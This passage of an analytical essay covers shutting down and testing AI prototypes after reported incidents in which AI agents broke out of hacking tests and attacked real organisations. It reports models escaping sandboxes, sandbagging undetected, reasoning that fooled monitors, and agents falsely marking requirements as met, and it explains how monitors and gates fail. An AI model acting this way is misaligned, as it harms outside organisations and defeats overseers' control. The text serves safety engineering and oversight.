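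When the on-call staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June, responders already knew that its agents were using the store as a way into the network, so slow detection doesn't explain this delay. Hacking tests naturally produce suspicious activity, which may be why the responders weren't more worried.

The responders' knowledge also did not reach the people with authority. OpenAI says that when it repaired the store on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

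Even after OpenAI decided to shut the models down, it needed time to find everything that was running. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. They later found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

Anthropic acted much faster once it suspected a problem. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began reviewing old transcripts and a day before it identified the three incidents. But it had taken about three months to detect the earliest incidents, and it had OpenAI's disclosure as a warning, which OpenAI's own staff did not have in June.

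OpenAI has since limited how long staff can take to decide. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If the teams paged about a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

Whether an hour is short enough depends on when the alarm comes. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server revealed credentials three minutes after agents uploaded a malicious file, and the credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. If the upload had triggered an alarm and people had taken the full hour to respond, they would have been too late to protect the credentials. The alarm would still have come more than ten hours before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. An alarm at the earlier escape,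 like the one in OpenAI's replay, would have come more than a day before the breach.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Stopping runs on suspicion wastes a lot of work when most suspicions are wrong. Suppose that one run in 10,000 contains a real violation, and a detector catches every violation but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it will raise one real alarm and about 100 false ones (9,999 × 0.01), so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. For half of the alarms to be real, the laboratory would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

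In Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs, Claude got into real organisations' systems in six. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for each real intrusion. At 15 minutes per alarm, staff would have spent more than 350 hours checking them.

In the first example, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time, and after a few weeks a reviewer may start to assume that every alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with training environments, the tasks and simulated surroundings in which its models learn. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so some of the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In the spring, problems had also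 been arriving faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. Anthropic doesn't attribute the wrong dismissals to tiredness, and a flawed training task is not the same as a violation, but the case shows that human reviewers can dismiss real alarms along with false ones.

Managers can measure this by planting harmless fake violations among the alarms and counting how many the reviewers miss. This also gives reviewers practice with violations, which they would otherwise almost never see. A second detector that works differently can also help. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms, five would remain for each real one, and staff could read those properly.

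### When to stop without asking

The laboratory can avoid some of this pressure by pausing the run automatically and letting a person decide whether to resume it. The prototype then does no further harm while the reviewer reads the logs, and a slow review only delays the research.

Automatic pauses are worthwhile if the harm they prevent costs more than the false stops. If an unnecessary pause costs $200 in lost work, 100 of them cost $20,000, so a real violation would have to do more than $20,000 of damage, on average, before a person could react. Deleting a spare copy of public test data would do far less damage than that, but leaking a firmware-signing key could easily do more.

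An automatic stop makes most sense when harm is fast or irreversible and a pause causes little disruption. If stopping would do damage, such as during a firmware update, a person should decide. A laboratory can use both, pausing automatically on weak evidence but requiring a human decision before cutting the power and losing the contents of memory.

Anthropic now uses an automatic stop in its hacking tests. When its detector detects a model trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic changed the detector for training, because a model that keeps losing rewards because of a monitor may learn to evade it. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't answer quickly. This is also a sensible default for a small laboratory, whose only on-call engineer may be asleep.

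Automatic stops also need a person behind them, because they can fail, as OpenAI's did in September.

### Why a government cannot quickly pull the plug

Neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity if a company lost control of an AI system, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. The rules for the power grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in such an emergency, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the system could have copied itself elsewhere.

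Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on moderately dangerous systems, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. In their example, a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the model breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted model or the hardware it runs on.

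They describe six responses, each more drastic than the last. The final column below applies them to an air-gapped laboratory that owns its building and its kill switch:

| Response | Who must act | Why it may fail | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Still a problem |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about | It cannot reach outside accounts |
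| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines | Copies can leave only if someone carries them out |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is compromised | Staff can act at once, but may refuse |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and data-centre companies | Officials have to reach many companies and may miss a route | There is no outside network link |
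| 6. Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad | The switch cuts the battery supply too |

Backup power is a serious obstacle to a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, writes that a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, left data centres on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes another outage in the region, in which data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup in about 30 seconds and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that a sudden cut could disturb other grid users while the AI system kept running.

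A laboratory that owns its power switch doesn't have to search for the hardware, get a court order or deal with backup generators. It can authorise any technician to cut the power and state in writing that nobody will be punished for a false alarm. If the laboratory rents space in a data centre, some of these obstacles return because the landlord may own the switch. The contract should then specify who can cut the power, at what hours, and how soon after a call.

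The remaining obstacles are human. Staff may disagree about whether a limit has been broken, or hesitate to stop a valuable run just before a deadline. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could cause such failures deliberately, by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown or feeding them false monitoring data.

A shutdown order also has to reach the right switch. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that an AI system can have switches at many levels, from a single chip to a data centre, an internet address or a user's account. A different company may control each one. Stopping a person from misusing a commercial model might require only an account ban, while stopping an escaped agent might require several companies to act together.

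Before ordering a shutdown, officials therefore need to know where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, who controls the switch and how to contact them. Afterwards, they have to check that the action worked. A laboratory can answer nearly all of these questions in advance and post the answers beside the corridor switch, but a government would have to answer many of them during the emergency.

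### The bills and their gap for testing

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would tackle part of this problem by requiring companies to keep a working way to shut their systems down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

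The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists what could trigger an order, including a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Department of Homeland Security could then order the company to limit or shut down the system, starting with milder measures where possible. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect the result. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

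Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The attack on Hugging Face was over within three days, so a government relying on these reports would usually be far too late to prevent the first harm. It could still stop a system that kept causing harm for weeks.

The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, might fall outside it because the breach began in such a test and the model mainly responsible was unreleased. However, a lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test.

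Some exclusion makes sense, because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and the government doesn't need a report every time they succeed. A better rule would exclude only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. As the bill stands, a company testing an unreleased prototype would have to rely on its own shutdown rules.

Other proposals are at an early stage. Feldgoise and colleagues point to a Senate bill, another House proposal and an executive order on kill switches that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September. California has since published a report on AI safety. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the report recommends emergency shutdown orders that would stay in force while a company appealed, and regular independent tests of shutdown procedures. Companies would have to prepare to stop training as well as public services,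 so these recommendations come closer to covering a testbed. The reporting deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.

These recommendations are not yet binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with the legislature to make them law. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could obstruct this, because the version introduced in Congress would bar states from adding new duties on incident reporting and outside audits. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

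### Should the government have the power?

The best argument for letting the government shut down an AI model is that the company may be unwilling to do so, or may not know that it should. US law doesn't require AI companies to keep a way to shut down their models, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Without a dedicated power, officials have to improvise. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to keep Anthropic's newest models from the public for a time, an approach Lieu called awkward.

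Opponents can point to the same episode, because the restriction affected people using the models for defence. Dozens of security specialists warned that the restriction could weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos, one of the models, shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, though more capable models might one day justify restrictions (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

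Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use the proposed Act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says officials are more likely to misuse the power, and that companies may treat the legal minimum as proof of safety and do no more. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier also object that it is unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

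Thierer is probably right about speed, but his point is a stronger objection to letting officials order a shutdown than to requiring companies to keep a working switch. A company that has practised shutting down its models can act within minutes of its own alarm, without waiting for an official. His worry about minimum standards applies more to the requirement to keep a switch, and regular tests by outsiders, as California's report recommends, would partly address it. The power to order a shutdown would matter most in a slow case like the one Colgan and colleagues imagine, where the harm builds up over weeks and the company can't see it or won't act.

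## How much clean testing would a zero-violation criterion need?

Besides a kill switch to end tests that go badly, a laboratory needs a rule for deciding when a prototype can move to a less restricted stage. One simple rule is a zero-violation criterion, which requires a stated amount of testing with no violations before the move. In the imagined laboratory, staff might connect the model to an internal company network once it has done 1,000 repair tasks without breaking a limit.

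No published proposal seems to fully define a zero-violation criterion. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes requiring approval before anyone uses an AI system, even inside the company that built it, and suggests that the system might first have to "pass a standardised suite of evaluations". Whoever sets that requirement would still have to decide how many runs it involves and whether one failure is enough to refuse approval.

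*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) says that a claim based on such a test should state its assumptions, the scenarios staff ran, the method of measurement and the remaining uncertainty. Before a system moves to the next stage, staff should also state which new assumption that stage will test and what will limit the damage. A laboratory that follows this advice still has to choose a pass mark. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing one. It calculates what can be concluded from a "clean sheet", a record in which an agent failed every attempt at the steps of a dangerous task.

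A gate can be worthless if its wording lets an agent certify its own work. *IACDM* (2026) describes a method for developing software with AI agents in which an agent asks to move to the next phase and a separate program decides. In early versions, the agent itself marked each requirement as met. One phase required a table of what the tests covered. Agents marked this requirement as met every time, but the table was almost always missing. For test results, the program now relies on a separate process that watches the tests run. A zero-violation rule should likewise take its count from the supervisor's log rather than the prototype's own account.

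### What to fix before the first run

Staff have to settle six things before testing starts. If they leave any of them open, someone can use it afterwards to turn a bad result into a clean one. A version for the imagined laboratory might look like this:

| What to fix | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Violation | Any attempt to change the logs or the supervisor, or a second request for something the supervisor has refused |
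| Unit | One repair task, from a clean restart to the end, lasting up to 10 hours |
| Conditions | Tasks drawn at random from a stated list that includes some impossible ones, with the tools the prototype will have at the next stage |
| Detector | The supervisor, with a measured share of planted violations that it catches |
| Stopping point | A fixed number of valid runs, or the first violation |
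| Restart | Any change to the weights, instructions, tools or limits |

The definition of a violation has to cover attempts. A prototype in an air-gapped room can't reach an outside computer, so if staff count only successes, a clean record shows that the room works but reveals little about the prototype. A mistyped address could also count as an attempt, so the wording in the table allows one refused request, unless it concerns the logs or the supervisor.

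A run counts as clean only if the monitoring was working. *HarnessSafe* (2026), which tests how attacks spread through the files and memory that agents keep, records that an agent never touched the planted material only if the monitoring would have detected it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, similarly treats a run with no usable result as missing. Staff can't simply drop the missing runs, because if whatever breaks a limit also tends to crash the log, those runs are more likely than the others to contain violations.

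The unit matters because a prototype may need several steps to do harm, and its odds depend on what it keeps between attempts. Suppose it has to complete four steps in order, and each attempt at a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about 100 × 0.001⁴, or 1 in 10 billion. If it keeps each completed step, the chance is about (100 × 0.001)⁴ ÷ 24, or 4 in a million.

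Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who give both formulas, apply the same reasoning to a test with four steps and ten failed attempts at each. If failures erase all progress, the chance of completing the task over 169 later attempts is at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If progress survives, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. OpenAI's agents kept their progress by leaving notes in the package store. Erasing the scratch space after each run removes that progress. A laboratory that doesn't erase it should treat a series of linked runs as a single unit.

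The restart rule is the most likely to cause arguments, because every restart means repeating a lot of testing. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) ties evidence to the exact build, policy and environment that produced it. For firmware, it adds details such as the board revision and compiler settings, because a program can compile without errors for the wrong board. For a prototype, it would be natural to tie the evidence to the set-up that staff signed together with the weights.

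### The basic calculation

If a prototype breaks a limit in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating controllers that learn by trial and error, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, where 45 clean runs are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%.

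After 1,000 clean repair tasks, the imagined laboratory could therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs. The 95% means that a prototype with a violation rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass the 2,995-run test only 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that this particular prototype is safe.

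A detector that catches only a share d of violations raises the bound to about 3 ÷ (nd), because a recorded violation then needs both a violation and a detection. The table also shows what happens if the test includes one violation, which raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n:

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs, perfect detector | Clean runs, detector catches half | Runs with one violation, perfect detector |
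|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 60,000 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 6 million | About 4.7 million |

The laboratory's measurement of d is also uncertain. If staff plant 50 fake violations and the supervisor catches all 50, they can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 94% of violations like the planted ones. Real violations may be harder to catch, and d may be lowest for the ones that matter most. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on transcripts of its own incidents. The monitors would have missed the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

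A rule that allows one violation can be as strict as a rule that allows none if it requires more runs. A prototype with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs with no violations, and the same chance of completing 4,742 runs with at most one. But the longer test is less likely to reject a good prototype. One with a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would fail the zero-violation test 26% of the time and the longer test 8% of the time. The zero-violation test needs fewer runs, and it also makes sense for violations so serious that one is enough to change everybody's mind about the prototype.

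### Testing until it passes

Staff must choose between these rules before testing starts. If they plan 2,995 runs but extend the test to 4,742 whenever they see a single violation, the chance of passing a prototype with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Restarting the count after every violation is much worse. If a laboratory requires 100 clean runs in a row, a prototype that breaks a limit once in 100 runs has a 37% chance of passing on any one try and a 90% chance of passing at least one of five. If staff keep going until it passes, they will need 173 runs on average. The requirement of 2,995 clean runs delays a pass but doesn't prevent it, since a prototype that breaks a limit once in 1,000 runs will eventually pass, after about 19,000 runs on average.

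This can happen without anyone being dishonest. After each violation, an engineer finds a plausible cause, changes an instruction and restarts the count. The new count is fair if the change works, but otherwise the prototype just gets another chance to pass by luck, with the same odds as before.

One remedy is to require more clean runs on each new try. Staff could allow a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass on the first try, 1.25% on the second, and keep halving it on each later try, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To rule out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, they would need 3,688 clean runs on the first try and 4,380 on the second.

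Singh describes a rule that avoids restarts by keeping a running score. Each clean run raises the score slightly, each violation lowers it a lot, and the prototype passes when the score reaches a preset level. If staff want to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 and hope for 1 in 10,000, a prototype with no violations passes after 3,327 runs, and each violation adds about 2,558 runs to that total. Staff can check the score as often as they like, because a prototype with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. For minor violations, this seems better than a zero-violation rule.

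The counts cover only violations that somebody thought to define. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) examines how likely a tester is to meet a kind of failure that has not yet appeared. A standard estimate, Good-Turing, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, but its usual upper bound is valid only if the tester fixed the number of observations in advance. The paper's bound is meant to hold at every stopping point. In tests on records of coding agents, it held throughout the first 3,000 observations 97.3% of the time. A laboratory could track ordinary failures this way. If new kinds are still appearing near the end of a test, the tasks have probably covered too few situations, even if the violation count is zero.

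### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July 2026 review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. At that rate, the chance that 10,000 runs contain no incident is:

(1 − 3 ÷ 141,006)^10,000 ≈ 81%

So a laboratory that required 10,000 clean runs would have approved models with this record about four times out of five. It would have needed about 141,000 runs, as many as the review covered, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident.

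Counting the six runs involved instead of the three incidents raises the rate to one in about 23,500 and lowers the chance of 10,000 clean runs to 65%. Neither estimate is quite right, because both assume that runs are independent, while these incidents shared a cause, the misconfigured environments at Irregular. The other runs may provide very little evidence of what a model does when it finds an open connection.

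Nobody had noticed the incidents before the review, so d was effectively zero for this kind of violation. With d at zero, 3 ÷ (nd) is infinite, and no number of apparently clean runs would have proved anything.

In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The total is now four incidents in seven runs, but the fourth came from outside the original 141,006, so dividing four by that number would give the wrong rate.

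Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The larger collection included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, as well as records from training. Most of these runs probably gave the model no reason to attack anything, so including them lowers the rate, to one in 120 million from a July figure more than 2,500 times higher, without making the models any safer.

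A few well-chosen tests can reveal more than many random ones, provided somebody thinks of the right situation. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the package incident, with a misconfigured task whose only solution was off limits. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. At a rate of 30%, nine runs give a 96% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, whereas 10,000 ordinary runs would probably have missed it. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

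### Rates too low to test

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that nobody could show by testing that software was reliable enough for the most critical aircraft systems, where the usual target is about one failure in a billion hours. By the calculation above, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand.

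In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. On American roads, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

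The imagined laboratory has an easier task if it sets a modest target. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a run takes 10 hours and the rack can run 20 copies of the model at once, the 2,995 runs needed to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 62 days. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take 171 years.

How low the rate needs to be depends on what happens next. If the next stage involves 10,000 runs, a prototype that breaks a limit once in 1,000 runs will break it about ten times there. Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, put the problem in a memorable way. If the only evidence is a long period without failure, the chance of getting through another period of the same length is only about even. If every violation rate seems equally likely at the start, the chance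 that n clean runs are followed by m more is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

With 2,995 clean runs, this gives a 50% chance of another 2,995 clean runs and a 95% chance of another 157. A laboratory could use the result to plan small steps, first allowing the prototype about 150 closely supervised runs at the next stage, then more as the clean record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this idea for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping".

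### Credit for earlier evidence

These calculations ignore anything known about the prototype before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts the RAND study's approach with a Bayesian one, which starts from what the assessors already believe about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. Assessors rarely know enough to say how likely each possible failure rate is. They may be able to say only that they are 80% confident the rate is below some value. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

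The following figures show how this would work for a laboratory that wants to be 95% confident that the violation rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Before testing, the assessors are confident to some degree that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. In the most pessimistic case, the rate is either exactly 1 in 10,000 or just above 1 in 1,000:

| Confidence before testing | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
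| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

Assessors who start out 80% confident need about 1,260 fewer runs than the basic calculation requires, while those who start at 50% need slightly more. The last row shows the danger of relying on prior confidence, because someone who starts out confident enough can skip the test entirely. The starting figure needs to rest on evidence other than the clean runs, and someone other than the prototype's developers should approve it before testing begins.

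Earlier versions of the same system are an obvious source of such evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that high initial confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. But each software version would still need some road testing, and for machine-learning components, relying on data from older versions is probably infeasible because nobody can explain well enough how the models work. NIST's *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (2024) proposes reusing test results from similar AI systems, which it says would be "a significant research advance". A laboratory should therefore be careful about giving a new model credit for its predecessor's clean record. A change in training can make a model worse, although Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the company's simulations.

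### Changing models and repeated tasks

Frequent changes to the model make the required number of runs hard to reach. If researchers retrain it every two weeks, the imagined rack can finish only 672 runs of each version, enough to rule out violation rates above about 1 in 220. The laboratory could freeze one version for two months to test it, but the researchers would have moved on to a better model by the time it passed. It makes more sense to save the long test for versions that are serious candidates for the next stage.

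Runs also resemble each other. A model that attempts the same task 100 times may make nearly the same choices each time, so the later attempts add little. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats of each task and r is the correlation between them. If staff run 30 tasks 100 times each and the correlation is 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If repeats of a task always have the same outcome, staff have only 30 independent runs and a bound of 9.5%, and 30 new tasks would help more than another 3,000 repeats.

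Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied this problem with conservative Bayesian methods. They found that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, because even good results will eventually lower that confidence. In some cases, a system that never fails earns less confidence than one that has failed a few times. This is probably because tests that all repeat the same easy case would also produce a clean record, whereas a few scattered failures show that the tests vary. They also found that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

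### When a prototype recognises the test

All the calculations assume that the prototype behaves the same way during the test as it will afterwards. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a similar condition their "transport assumption" and stress that the test can't check it. Babcock and colleagues had already expected an AI that knew it was being tested to try to pass.

Developers now take this possibility seriously. Anthropic investigated whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and covered the subject in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model separately addresses whether the model could undermine the assessment of its own behaviour. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and disagreed with Anthropic mainly about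 how sensitive the assessment was, which is d in the terms used here.

According to News Anyway, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers set up adversarial settings, the model can deliberately underperform in evaluations without anyone detecting it. It is also reported to be less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. This doesn't show that Astra deliberately underperforms in ordinary tests, but a laboratory can no longer assume that a model of this kind is unable to.

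Singh shows why more testing can't prevent violations that begin only after approval. He considers an outside attacker who waits until a system is approved and then interferes, but the same arithmetic applies to a prototype that changes its own behaviour. Suppose approval allows 1,000 unsupervised runs, the prototype would break a limit in 10% of them, and the test approves well-behaved systems 95% of the time. The expected number of violations is then 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 95, however long the test lasts. Only continued monitoring after approval, or limits on what the system can do, will reduce it. In one of Singh's experiments, monitoring that could withdraw approval cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, although the system also did fewer tasks.

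Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The earlier incidents are a reason not to dismiss the results, since Mythos 5 also said its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems. A laboratory could run versions of the same task that differ in realism and compare the violation rates. If the rates differ, it should count the runs of each version separately.

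### What a zero target does to reporting

If a violation occurs on run 2,900, the team in the imagined laboratory loses about 60 days of testing. Everyone involved then has a reason to call it a glitch in the log, a fault in the task or a harmless misunderstanding, and that incentive gets stronger as the count of clean runs nears its target. This is an argument from incentives, and it is hard to say how strong the effect would be in an AI laboratory.

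Under a zero-violation criterion, poor monitoring also makes a prototype more likely to pass. A prototype that breaks a limit once in 5,000 runs has a 55% chance of passing a test of 2,995 runs if the detector is perfect. The chance rises to 74% if the detector catches half of all violations, and to 94% if it catches a tenth. To remove this advantage, the required number of runs should depend on d, the measured share of violations the detector catches, so that a laboratory whose detector catches half has to do twice as many runs.

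Searching old records also costs money and can only turn a clean record into a bad one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive finding out can be. A company that never looks therefore has nothing to report. Anthropic searched anyway. It described its approach as a "blameless postmortem culture" and treated the fixes as its own responsibility, even though a partner had shared in the mistake.

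Staff also need a legitimate way to dispute a violation. In *IACDM*, workarounds appeared when a gate stayed closed even though the requirement had been met and there was no proper way to proceed. A laboratory could let someone outside the team rule on disputed cases within a day and keep every ruling on file, including those that overturn a violation. It could also record near misses, such as a single refused request, without restarting the count, so that the team isn't penalized for reporting them.

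## What else must be shown before a prototype leaves isolation?

Suppose the model in the imagined laboratory completes 2,995 repair tasks and the log records no violation. The model may have behaved well, the barrier may have left it no real chance to do anything else, or it may have broken a limit without anyone noticing. The log would look the same in all three cases, but only good behaviour is a reason to give the model more freedom.

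Good behaviour is informative only if the model had a chance to behave badly. Staff should therefore plant opportunities to misbehave in some tasks, such as a file containing a password that the model is not permitted to use, and count those tasks separately. If only 40 of the 2,995 tasks contained an opportunity and the model took none, staff can be 95% confident that it takes fewer than about 7% of such opportunities, a much weaker bound than the 1 in 1,000 suggested by the full count.

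The barrier and the monitoring are parts of the laboratory, so staff can test both without the prototype.

### Checking the barrier before each run

Before loading the prototype, staff can run a small test program with exactly the permissions the prototype will have. The program tries to contact a receiver that the laboratory owns outside the room. It also tries to send messages out through every service the prototype can use, including those that look up names, set clocks and supply software. The agent that reached a chatbot in September used a supporting service of this kind.

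If the test program fails to reach an outside network, the cause may be a mistyped address rather than isolation, so staff should first confirm that the program can reach a receiver connected inside the room. They also need to search for radio signals, because testing the network cables won't find a mobile modem in a cooling unit.

The result is valid only for the moment of the test. With monthly checks, a gap in the isolation could stay open for weeks, just as a fault in the kill switch could stay hidden. Checking before and after every ten-hour run limits that time to one run, so staff know which run to treat as suspect.

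### Breaking the safeguards on purpose

A watchdog, a supervisor and a switch can each pass a separate test and still fail as a chain. In September, OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm on time, but the automatic shutdown that should have followed did not work. Fault injection tests the whole chain. An engineer replaces the prototype with a harmless program, deliberately causes a fault, and times the response. For the imagined laboratory, the list might begin like this:

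| Injected fault | Correct response | What a wrong response would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the supervisor | The watchdog cuts the power | Another program is still sending the pulses |
| Fill the log disk | The run pauses | Commands go ahead without a record |
| Unplug the stop wire | The rack shuts down | The switch is waiting for a message |
| Set the supervisor's clock back an hour | The run pauses | The stop system ignores the alarm as out of date |
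| Send a forbidden command while every processor is busy | The supervisor refuses it | The check times out and lets the command through |

Real failures often combine two faults, such as a full disk and a slow processor. Ten faults make 45 pairs, which take seven and a half hours to test at ten minutes each. Testing every group of three would take another 20 hours, so engineers will have to choose among the larger combinations. They can inject only the faults they think of. Afterwards, they have to check that they have removed every fault they injected.

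The kill switch must also be tested at full load. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts from a 415-volt three-phase supply takes about 167 amps through each contact, but might take only a fifth of that when idle. Opening a contact under a large current creates an arc that can damage the contact, so a test on an idle rack would not show whether the switch can safely interrupt the full current. Repeated full-load tests wear the contacts out, so staff might do one before each prototype's first run and use tests that cause less wear between those.

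### What a formal proof covers

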